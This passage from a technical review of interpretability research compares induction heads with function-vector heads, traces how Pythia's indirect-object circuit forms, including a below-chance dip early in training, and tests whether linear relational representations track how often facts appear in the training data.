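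Xu explains this by treating the search for an earlier occurrence as one step of induction. The usual two-head circuit has no such step, because the induction head finds [B] directly. The explanation fits better with the second mechanism, which uses stored positions and which Elhage and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. A duplicate-token head could supply the position of the first [A], and a later head could then attend to the token after it. The ablations show that these heads matter for the test, but they don't show which mechanism the heads belong to.

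The evidence for turnover has several limits. Each model had one training run, so another run might lose more heads or fewer. Only OLMoE had faded heads that became duplicate-token heads. Xu estimated the effect of random ablations from only four to eight repeats. The finished models got few of the test items right, but accuracy must have been higher early in training, because removing heads at that stage lowered it by 10.2 points. The drops at the two checkpoints are therefore hard to compare directly.

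The test also uses synthetic text, which matters most for the claim that sinks are inert. A head that attends to the first token of random text may do something else in a prompt with worked examples, and Xu did not test this.

### Function-vector heads

A function vector is a summary of a task that researchers can extract from a model's attention heads. Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" and the model answers "late". Certain heads produce similar outputs on many prompts about opposites. If researchers add the average of those outputs to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often gives opposites. Function-vector heads are the heads that supply this vector.

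In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They scored each head in three steps:

1. They averaged the head's output over many prompts for one task to get a vector *ā*.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
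3. They replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with *ā* and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

The function-vector score is therefore

S = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, output = *ā*) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt),

averaged over prompts and tasks.

The strongest induction heads and the strongest function-vector heads were mostly different. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% by both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated, and in most models a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

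Because of this correlation, removing the top induction heads may lower few-shot accuracy because some of those heads also carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they kept any that were in the top 2% by function-vector score, and vice versa. They replaced each removed head's output with its average.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" measured how removing attention heads affects few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples per prompt. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. But some induction heads are also function-vector heads, and when those were left in place, removing the other induction heads from models above 1B parameters had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads that were not also induction heads still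 caused a large drop. The gap between the two types widened with model size. In Pythia 70M, the smallest model, they mattered about equally.

The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models above 345M parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had a clearly larger effect than removing random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues traced nearly all of the difference in small attention-only models to induction heads. But the two results do not directly contradict each other, because the models here have MLPs and the exclusion leaves some induction heads in place.

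In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on three newly trained 3B models: a conventional one, a "grown" one that started with four layers and gained more by copying existing ones, and a "looped" one that applies one block of layers twice. As in the earlier test, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot scores more in all three models, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

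The measurements at each position help explain why the two metrics disagree. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while removing induction heads raised it more as the context grew. The token-loss difference compares the loss at positions 50 and 500, so damage that is equal at both cancels out. In the conventional model, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more than removing induction heads did, even late in the text, but it barely changed the difference.

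The balance between the two types also depends on how a model is built. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the conventional one did, for few-shot tasks and for later tokens. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads at the end of training descended from two heads that were already strong before the first layers were copied. So the turnover Xu saw is not inevitable, at least when the training method duplicates early heads.

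### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored heads at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as the function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the other direction.

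They suggest two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, and are replaced because function-vector heads work better for few-shot tasks. Or a function-vector head may combine induction with another mechanism, so that its induction score drops as it starts to do several things. The first explanation does not cover function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, because removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still hurts accuracy a lot.

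The one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Function-vector scores rise late, after induction scores have peaked, so heads had little opportunity to change in the other direction. The late rise may also be partly due to how the score is defined. It measures the increase in the probability of the right answer, so it will stay low while the model is too weak to do the task, even if a head already carries some information about the task.

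Xu's results raise the possibility that some heads that appear to have stopped acting as induction heads now carry function vectors. Both studies include Pythia 1B, but Yin and Steinhardt used the version trained on deduplicated data, so the same label refers to different heads in the two studies. Measuring each head's induction and function-vector scores in one model, at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000, would show whether this change happens.

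### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues changed the training to test whether few-shot ability needs induction heads in order to develop. In their method, called HAPAX, the model reads ordinary text but gets no training signal at positions where copying would give the right answer. If a pair of tokens has already appeared in the context, the second token of any later occurrence does not count towards the loss. Formally, the method leaves out position *j* whenever an earlier position *i* satisfies

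(*x*_{i−1}, *x*_i) = (*x*_{j−1}, *x*_j).

This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. The researchers compared the resulting 1B model with a standard one trained for the same 19,900 steps on the same text.

The intervention greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the standard model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the HAPAX model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen positions scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone did not cause the drop. Only one head in the HAPAX model exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8, and it developed gradually.

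The effect on few-shot accuracy depended on the task. In "extractive" tasks, the answer appears in the prompt. Accuracy at choosing the first of three listed words, for example, fell from 94.9% for the standard model to 19.1% for HAPAX, and accuracy on most other extractive tasks also fell. In "abstractive" tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the answer is not in the prompt. Average accuracy on 34 of these was 20.6% for the standard model and 19.5% for HAPAX.

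Some abstractive tasks have only a few possible answers, so a model can do fairly well by repeating an answer from the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the correct answer never appeared in the examples. The standard model fell to 15.1% and HAPAX rose to 22.1%. This version puts a model that copies at a disadvantage, because every answer it could copy is wrong. Translation and word-form tasks are a fairer comparison, since excluding the answer barely changed the scores on them. HAPAX also scored higher on these, with 6.1% against the standard model's 4.3% for translation and about 40% against 30% for word-form and related vocabulary tasks.

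Abstractive ability also appeared at about the same time in both models. In the two extra pairs of runs, which used different seeds and hardware, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose in both models together. A 2.8B pair ended with similar results, 23.0% for the standard model and 25.2% for HAPAX. Function-vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and abstractive tasks still depended on them.

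This kind of few-shot learning therefore does not require a sudden burst of strong induction heads. HAPAX weakened induction heads without eliminating them, so it remains unclear whether the learning could develop with none at all. When the researchers instead penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual place, so a low prefix-matching score does not prove that a model has lost the ability to copy.

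The HAPAX model's token-loss difference never made the usual jump and eventually fell below zero. This is partly a direct result of the method, because the score includes repeated passages that the model was not trained to predict. Şahin and colleagues also made a more informative measurement, using only positions where copying could not help, and the standard model showed no jump there either. The jump in the 2022 study therefore probably reflects copying rather than a general improvement in learning from context.

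### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the reverse. They trained models of 0.13B, 0.5B and 1B parameters on the deduplicated Pile and added snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice. At first a snippet came before about half of the text samples, and the proportion fell steadily to zero. These models were trained with the same total computation as models trained only on natural text.

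The extra practice produced earlier induction heads at the two smaller sizes but hardly changed few-shot performance. At 1B, the model trained on natural text had both the stronger early peak in induction scores and the better results on simple function tasks. Since induction and few-shot ability went together at 1B, the smaller models are better evidence that stronger induction heads need not improve few-shot accuracy.

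Sabry and Belz also found that removing the top induction heads from the 1B natural-text model cut its score on function tasks by 19.5%, while removing random heads cut it by 4.0%. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal. They also removed the highest-scoring head in each of the 30 layers, and only 12 of those heads had a positive induction score. In the smallest natural-text model, removing random heads improved the score by 17%, which suggests that the measurements are noisy.

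### What defenders of the 2022 claim can reply

Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks, and they assumed it would correlate with few-shot ability on average. Later ablations mostly support its link with induction heads in larger models, but the newer results undermine the assumption about few-shot ability. These results don't contradict the finding that induction heads and the token-loss difference rise together, but they make it a poor basis for claims about few-shot learning in large models.

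Some tasks do depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while removing random heads had little effect. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the single best induction head from Pythia 160M or 410M significantly reduced copying, but removing the MLPs in the same layer did at least as much damage. In both tests, models do better by continuing patterns in the prompt, as they do in the extractive tasks where performance fell under HAPAX. Many practical uses of few-shot prompts also involve finding an answer in the text.

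Defenders of induction heads can also point to timing. In the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, some 15,000 steps before function-vector heads were clearly detectable. Induction heads could therefore have produced the early gains, even if other heads took over later. The HAPAX runs are evidence against this explanation for abstractive tasks, because accuracy on those tasks rose just as early without the burst of induction heads. They are not evidence against it for extractive tasks.

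The most ambitious reply is that function-vector heads are a kind of induction head. The 2022 hypothesis included "fuzzy" induction, in which a model continues a pattern that only roughly matches an earlier one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that earlier research found a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction heads", which follow abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first.

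That paper tested the connection in Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to a prompt with no examples raised accuracy on the pattern ABA from 1% to 86%. With the symbolic induction heads also disabled, accuracy was still 65%. On ABB, the vector raised accuracy to 89%, and disabling the heads made no difference. The vector could therefore replace all of what the heads normally supply for ABB and much of it for ABA, as we would expect if the heads help to produce the vector.

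Studies have also found other types of head that resemble induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads that copy whole concepts spanning several tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high. Some heads pass on the rule "add one" from the examples much as an induction head passes on a token, but none of them are among the function-vector heads.

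Counting all these heads as induction heads would make the 2022 hypothesis more plausible but harder to test. The formation dates for Pythia and OLMo use the original, narrower definition, so anyone defending the hypothesis under the broader definition would have to measure separately when the other heads form. In Pythia, the function-vector heads would be dated to around 34 billion tokens, well after the jump that the hypothesis was meant to explain.

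## Following the indirect-object circuit through training

Induction heads can be tracked with a single score, but many tasks depend on several kinds of head working together. The best-studied of these tasks is indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Two studies have followed this task through Pythia's checkpoints. The first, from 2024, found that once the models' method has formed, it stays the same even as the individual heads that carry it out change. The second, from October 2026, found that models prefer the wrong name for a period before the method is complete.

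### The task and the heads involved

The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice. The usual score is the logit difference at the final position:

LD = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln P(Mary) − ln P(John).

An LD of 0.7 means the model gives "Mary" about twice the probability of "John". Forced-choice accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive LD, so random guessing gives 50%. A model can score well on both measures even if neither name is its top prediction.

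Researchers traced the task in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises how those heads divide the work. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads use that information to steer later heads away from "John". Name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Copy suppression heads also affect performance. They attend to words in the context that earlier layers already predict, and lower the probability of those words. In GPT-2 Small, they hurt performance by lowering the probability of the correct name, "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia these heads help, because they mostly lower the probability of the repeated name.

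### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

Tigges and colleagues did the first broad study of how such circuits develop in Pythia. They searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of models from 70M to 2.8B parameters, and measured only performance in the 6.9B and 12B models. They covered four tasks: indirect objects, gendered pronouns, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which a model has to predict an end year for a war that is later than its start year. They left out OLMo because checkpoints were missing at the time.

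Their search method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, treats the model as a network of heads and MLPs joined by edges. For the indirect-object task, it works as follows:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John".
2. For each edge, use gradients to estimate how much the score would change if that edge carried its activation from the corrupted prompt.
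3. Rank the edges by the absolute size of this estimate and keep the top *n*.
4. Run the model with corrupted activations on all the other edges, and check whether it keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance.
5. Search for the smallest *n* that passes, from a single edge up to 5% of all edges.

The gradient estimates are less accurate than corrupting each edge in turn, but the number of passes they require doesn't grow with the size of the model. That makes it feasible to search hundreds of checkpoints.

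A circuit that meets the 80% rule reproduces most of the behaviour but may lack some components the model uses. It's also unclear what 80% of the performance would mean when the model can't do the task and the LD is close to zero or negative. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from early checkpoints, where models do the task poorly, generally not meaningful.

Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or as the models learned the indirect-object task. Copy suppression heads emerged over a similar period, but faster in some models than in others. Tigges and colleagues concluded that these heads were probably responsible for the new ability, though they did not test this by interfering with the heads' formation.

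The models from 410M to 2.8B learned the indirect-object task soonest, while the 6.9B and 12B models progressed more like the 160M model. EleutherAI reportedly initialised the two largest models differently from the rest, so their size may not be why they learned more slowly.

### The heads change but the algorithm stays

In Pythia 160M, head L4.H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which makes the next item in a sequence more likely, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role late in training, just as another head took over. Performance on the tasks stayed level throughout.

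To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided the finished indirect-object circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name movers, which act on the output together with the copy suppression heads. The researchers then used path patching, which changes a head's output only along a chosen route, to calculate for each step

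share = effect of the heads of the expected types / effect of all heads that could act at that step.

The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. If unfamiliar heads had taken over a step, its share would have dropped. The researchers measured every checkpoint of the 160M model after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the corresponding checkpoints for larger models.

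This is good evidence that a circuit can persist after individual heads drop out of it, but only for the later part of training, because the test begins once every type of head is present. The plotted curves start at roughly 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through training.

The attention heads used for subject-verb agreement also change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that in Pythia 1B, information about whether the subject is singular or plural first travels mainly through attention head L15.H7 and later through L13.H7. The route through the neurons that feed into these heads or read from them also changes, and it comes to involve fewer neurons.

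A circuit's components can change without the computation changing. Dutta and Gurevych (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. The circuits' structures differed as though each circuit specialised in one kind of token, but these differences did not correspond to differences in function. Low overlap between circuits at two checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the model works differently, so Tigges and colleagues were right to test the algorithm separately.

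### Below chance, then nearly perfect

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked at the period before the circuit is complete. They found that accuracy starts near 50%, falls well below that, and then climbs towards 100%. In Pythia 160M, the lowest point among the public checkpoints was 31.7%, at step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens). The 410M model fell to 29.3% at the same step, and the 1B model to 36.3% at step 1,000.

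The 160M model kept getting better at predicting ordinary text during this time. Its loss on a fixed sample from the Pile fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so the loss alone would not have revealed the reversal.

The dip is a change in the relative probability of two names. At step 2,000, the 160M model gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on nearly 99% of prompts neither name was its top prediction. The result doesn't depend on the original sentences, since accuracy was 34.2% with new names and templates and only 2.9% on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording.

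### Replacing the second mention

Dahiya and Blondin used activation patching to locate the problem within the sentence. This method replaces part of a model's internal state during a run and lets the rest of the computation continue. They ran a second prompt in which someone else, such as Alice, gave the drink. They then replaced the activation at the second "John" with the one at "Alice" in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model.

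At step 2,000, the replacement raised the average LD by 0.953, from −0.753 to +0.200, enough to make the model prefer "Mary" on average. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the average LD by 4.123, from +3.790 to −0.333. The model's state at the second "John" therefore worked against the preference for "Mary" at step 2,000 but was necessary for it by the end of training.

A random vector of the same length had almost the same effects, +0.920 and −4.126, so the effects came mostly from losing the original state, whichever name replaced it. Random replacements at three other positions also had large effects, but none of those effects changed sign between the two checkpoints.

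This experiment identifies a position but not what is wrong there. The model had probably already detected the repetition. In an earlier version of the work, *Detection Without Suppression*, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) used the state at the second mention to classify whether the name was a repeat, and it was 99% accurate during the dip. The probe already reached about 89% in an untrained model, though, so much of that information was available without any learning.

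The probe didn't find the cause of the error either. When Dahiya and Blondin removed the direction it used to detect repetition, accuracy at step 2,000 fell further, to as low as 23.0%. Information that a probe can read from a model's activations doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour being studied.

### Replacing the heads that copy "John"

Dahiya and Blondin next searched for attention heads that pushed the early model towards the repeated name. They replaced the output of one head at a time and kept the heads whose replacement shifted the model towards "Mary". This left 21 of the 144 heads in Pythia 160M, 17 of 384 in the 410M and 22 of 128 in the 1B. They fixed each set before measuring its effect with new names and sentence templates.

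They replaced each head's output at the final position with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated. Using outputs from a single other prompt could have misled them, because that prompt has its own names. If those outputs made the model more likely to predict "Alice", "John" might become less likely for that reason alone.

The LD rose by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M and 0.381 in the 1B, so these heads contributed to the error in all three. A stricter test also compared "Mary" with a third, unrelated name. The gain on this test was clearly above zero for the 160M and 410M but not for the 1B. The uncertainty intervals are only a rough guide, because the test prompts came from three groups of templates.

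In the 160M model, the effect was also specific to the selected heads. The researchers built 200 comparison sets of heads from the same layers with similar attention patterns and output strength. On a new set of prompts, replacing the selected heads raised the LD by 1.092, while replacing the best comparison set raised it by only 0.056.

Dahiya and Blondin needed another experiment to show that the heads copy a name. They changed only what the selected heads read at the first "John", replacing its values with those for "Mary". In the 160M model, the logit for "John" fell by 2.025 and the logit for "Mary" rose by 2.257, as would be expected if the heads were copying the name they read.

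The dip resembles the "Mrs Potter" errors that Olsson and colleagues saw once induction heads had formed. In both cases, a tendency to copy helps on most text but gives the wrong answer in a particular kind of sentence.

### Transplanting a head from the end of training

Recovery requires something to counteract the copying. In the finished models, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the single head whose replacement most reduced the preference for "Mary". In the 160M model this was L8.H9, which lowers the logit of "John". The share of its attention from the final position that went to the second "John" was under 1% at step 2,000, 85% by step 3,000, and 93% at the end of training.

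They then copied this head's final query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the low point, leaving every other weight as it was. This is a weight transplant, and it differs from activation patching because the transplanted head computes its own output from whatever the early model gives it. The share of the improvement it recovers is

(LD after transplant − LD at the low point) / (final LD − LD at the low point).

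| Pythia model | LD at low point | After transplant | End of training | Share recovered | Accuracy before and after transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | +3.790 | 35.3% | 31.7% → 68.7% |
| 410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | +3.093 | 67.9% | 29.3% → 89.3% |
| 1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | +3.226 | 40.5% | 36.3% → 81.0% |

Adding later weights does not help in general. Transplanting eight random heads at once recovered at most 10.7% and made the 160M model slightly worse. Multiplying the output of the early version of L8.H9 by 16 raised accuracy only to 36.3%, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just produce a stronger output. In the 410M model, adding eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share recovered from 67.9% to 88.1%.

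L8.H9 can find the second "John" only by using information from earlier layers, so the transplant also implies that much of this information was in place by step 2,000. Recovery then depended largely on later heads learning to use it.

This is stronger evidence for a developmental claim than seeing a head and an ability appear together. It shows that the head's learned weights are enough to produce part of the recovery, but not that the recovery would have failed without this head. Replacing L8.H9's output in the finished 160M model leaves accuracy at 78%, so other heads can perform much of the task.

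### Retraining for closer checkpoints

In the official 160M model, the low point is at step 2,000, but the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the true minimum could be anywhere between those two. L8.H9 also goes from almost inactive to strongly active between one checkpoint and the next. Dahiya and Blondin therefore trained another 160M model with the same architecture. According to their model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), they saved it every 50 steps from step 100 to 3,000, then every 200 steps until the run ended at step 10,000.

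The low point in the new run came at step 2,850, or about 6 billion tokens. This is not a more precise date for the official model's low point, because the new run differed in its seed and training data as well as its checkpoint spacing. It trained on a stream of the deduplicated Pile. Its loss differed from the official deduplicated model's by 0.287 at step 1,000, but the two stayed within 0.056 of each other from step 2,000 onwards.

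The closer spacing was most useful for establishing the order of events. Dahiya and Blondin applied the same intervention to the copying heads and to 15 suppressing heads chosen at the end of the run. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested this way, so they may have become harmful earlier. The suppressing heads first became reliably helpful at step 6,000. The intervals don't overlap, which supports the claim that copying came first.

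Other evidence from the retrained model is weaker. Averaging out its 12 copying heads improved the LD by only 0.180, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.362. The selected heads scored 0.319 when tested against 200 comparison sets, the best of which scored 0.316. The copying heads in this run are therefore harder to distinguish from similar heads than the official model's copying heads are.

### Nine further runs and OLMo

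Dahiya and Blondin also tested nine 160M models from PolyPythias, which differ in seed, data order or initial weights. All nine fell below chance, with low points that ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. Changing the second "John" in the prompt to another name raised the LD in every run, by 1.076 on average. But four of the nine models still gave "John" a slightly higher probability than "Mary" after this change, so repetition can't account for the whole error. Dahiya and Blondin did not look for copying heads in these runs.

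The evidence from OLMo is weaker. At its first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps and 4 billion tokens, OLMo 1B had an accuracy of 43.7% and an LD of −0.220. Replacing the activation at the second mention raised the LD by 0.045, which leaves most of the error. At the end of training, the same replacement lowered the LD by 5.137. The effect does change sign, but the early effect is about a twentieth of the one in Pythia 160M. With only one early checkpoint tested, we also can't tell whether OLMo's accuracy was ever below 43.7%.

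In two GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, the components began to contribute in the same order as in Pythia. At step 1,500, replacing the first MLP's output with its output from a prompt without the repetition raised the logit difference by 1.123 in one model and 1.472 in the other. Doing the same to the head that would later do most of the suppressing had almost no effect then. By the end of training, both components contributed, though the suppressing head was different in each model.

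### What remains unexplained

Dahiya and Blondin limit their account of copying and suppression to the three Pythia models in which they examined the heads. The other models show related reversals, but other mechanisms may produce them. All the tasks are artificial, and most of the models are small.

They also don't know why copying develops first. There might be nothing to suppress until the model has begun to promote the repeated name, or the order might come from the training text. They built a toy task to see whether the text alone could produce a dip. Between 90% and 98% of the examples rewarded copying the last symbol, and the rest required a different answer. All ten small models trained on it fell below chance on the rarer examples, so a mixture of this kind can produce a dip. This doesn't establish that the Pile has the same effect. Two small models trained only on web text did develop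 the bias against the correct name, but neither recovered strongly.

### Why the 2024 study missed the dip

Tigges and colleagues wrote that once models begin learning a task, their performance is "generally non-decreasing". Read strictly, this is compatible with the dip, which comes before the models improve at the task. But the interventions show that the early model has already learned a computation that favours the wrong name, and a reader of that statement could easily conclude that nothing of interest happens before the improvement.

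Tigges and colleagues measured performance at all the checkpoints, including step 2,000, so the checkpoints were not the problem. The small test set was not the problem either. With 70 independent prompts, the standard error of an accuracy near 32% is about 6 percentage points, so the result would still have been clearly distinguishable from 50%.

The choice of measure probably mattered more. They plotted LD, which in the 160M model falls to about −0.75 and then rises to 3.8, so the dip looks minor beside the later climb. Over the same dip, accuracy falls from chance to one in three. The rest of their analysis skipped this period, because the 80% rule is of little use when performance is negative and the test of the algorithm started only after all the types of head had appeared.

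Performance can also fall on other tasks. Dahiya and Blondin tested prompts that state the capitals of two countries and then ask for the first one again. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then rose to 91.7% by the end. The 160M and 1B models scored 32.0% and 26.7% at step 1,000 on greater-than, one of the four tasks in the 2024 study. Subject-verb agreement showed no comparable reversal, so a dip isn't a necessary stage in learning a task.

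The two studies agree about the finished circuit. Tigges and colleagues' diagram of Pythia 160M includes L8.H9 as a copy suppression head that helps, and Dahiya and Blondin selected the same head by a different method. This agreement suggests that both studies used the same version of the model.

Five of the 14 heads in the finished circuit are among the 21 that copied the wrong name at step 2,000, when about two would be expected by chance. Neither paper discusses this overlap, which appears when their head lists are compared. The five include the name movers L8.H2 and L10.H7. Dahiya and Blondin found that in the official 160M model, the copying heads as a group eventually became helpful. Some of them may therefore have kept copying names throughout and become useful once other heads directed them to the right name. Tracking which name L8.H2 and L10.H7 attend to between steps 2,000 and 14,000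 would test this.

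## Testing whether representations follow training-data frequency

An induction head can continue a pattern of tokens that never appeared together in the training data, but a model can't learn the capital of Nauru unless its training data mentions it. Many researchers therefore expect models to represent common things better than rare ones, or in a simpler way. Testing this requires measuring how a model represents something and counting how often that thing appeared in its training data, a count that outsiders can't make for closed models.

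### Dictionary features in a closed model

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features from a model's activations. The researchers then looked for features that represent particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Chemical elements that appear often in text almost always had a feature, while those that appear rarely did not. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

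The researchers counted these concepts in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. That text also resembled Sonnet's own training data, so they couldn't tell which of the two mattered. A borough may lack a feature because it was rare in Sonnet's training data or because it was rare in the dictionary's. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of active features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. Because this cut-off changes with the size of the dictionary, it is at least partly a property of the dictionary.

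*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) partially tests this claim in GPT-2. Dictionaries reconstructed the model's activations more accurately, and with fewer features, for common short sequences of tokens than for rare ones. This fits the claim, but a dictionary also tends to do best on whatever was common in its own training text. With an open model, a researcher could separate the two explanations by training the dictionary on text where the concepts appear at different frequencies than in the model's corpus.

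### Measuring whether a relation is linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested a related claim in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using models with public training data. They tested whether a model gets from a subject to an object, such as from a country to its capital, by approximately a single linear map, and they did so without dictionaries.

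Suppose a prompt gives five countries with their capitals and then asks for the capital of Japan. Let *s* be the model's vector at "Japan" in a middle layer, and *o* the final vector from which it predicts "Tokyo". The computation between them, *F*, passes through many nonlinear layers. A linear relational embedding approximates it with one matrix and one vector, which are the same for every country:

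*F*(*s*, *c*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*,

where *c* is the rest of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight example countries:

*W* = mean of *J_i*, and *b* = mean of [*F*(*s_i*, *c_i*) − *J_i s_i*].

Here *J_i* is the Jacobian for country *i*, a matrix that shows how much each number in *o* changes when a number in *s* changes slightly. If *F* were exactly linear, every country would have the same Jacobian and the approximation would be perfect. In practice *W* underestimates how much the answer depends on the subject, so the researchers multiply *W* by a factor they choose separately for each relation.

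Two scores measure the quality of the map. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map gives the same token as the model, whether or not the model is right. It can be misleading early in training, because a model that answers "Paris" for every country is easy to imitate. Merullo and colleagues therefore preferred causality, which tests whether the map can be used to change the model's answer. To turn "Tokyo" into "Cairo", they run the map backwards and add

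Δ*s* = *W*⁺(*o*′ − *o*)

to the vector at "Japan", where *o*′ is the final vector for "Cairo" and *W*⁺ is an approximate inverse of *W*. Causality is the share of such edits that switch the prediction to the new object.

They started with 25 factual relations, including capital cities, company headquarters and people's mothers. They dropped one, which matches landmarks to continents, because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. The relations contain 10,488 different subjects and objects.

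### Counting what the model had read

Merullo and colleagues estimated how often text states a fact by using the co-occurrence count, which is how often the fact's subject and object appear together. Search indexes can supply such counts for public corpora. What's in My Big Data covers Dolma and the Pile and counts the documents that contain both terms. Infini-gram counts how often an exact string of words occurs in a corpus. Both indexes cover the corpus as a whole, so neither can show the text a model had been trained on by a particular step.

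Merullo and colleagues wrote a tool called Batch Search, which goes through the tokenized batches in training order and records where each chosen term appears. Two terms count as co-occurring if they appear in the same training sequence. Searching about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma for the roughly 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 CPUs.

Counting by sequence is more accurate because a document index also counts pairs that packing has split between two sequences. The difference was small when Merullo and colleagues compared the two counts for the last OLMo checkpoint. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.94, so the sequence counts were about 6% lower, and the correlation was 0.99. An index is therefore accurate enough for most questions about a finished model.

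The exact method matters more for earlier checkpoints, especially for rare pairs. If a pair occurs 1,000 times in a well-shuffled corpus of 2 trillion tokens, it is expected to occur about 20 times in the first 41 billion, but the actual count would typically differ by four or five, or roughly 20%, by chance. For a pair that occurs 50,000 times, the expected early count is about 1,000 and the typical error is only 3%.

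Counting in the wrong corpus causes a larger error. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) uses counts from Dolma 1.7 for 11 models, including Olmo 3, which Ai2 trained on the later Dolma 3. The paper describes the counts as a proxy. They are reasonable for ranking famous and obscure subjects, but would not support a claim about a specific number of occurrences.

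### Results for OLMo and GPT-J

Merullo and colleagues examined the April 2024 version of OLMo 7B and the July 2024 version of OLMo 1B at eight checkpoints each, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. They also tested the finished GPT-J, an older 6B model trained on the Pile, using document counts because they didn't have its training batches.

In OLMo, causality correlated more strongly with subject-object co-occurrence counts (*r* = 0.82) than with counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Average causality was above 0.9, which the researchers call nearly perfectly linear, for relations whose average co-occurrence count exceeded about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B.

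The count needed for a good linear map seemed not to depend on the stage of training. Relations between very common terms already had good linear maps at 41 billion tokens, 2% of the way through. This is evidence that the total count matters rather than the rate. Within one checkpoint the two can't be told apart, because a pair with twice the rate also has twice the count. Between the first and last checkpoints, however, the total grows about 49-fold while the rate stays the same. If the rate mattered instead, the count needed would also grow about 49-fold, but Merullo and colleagues saw no such shift.

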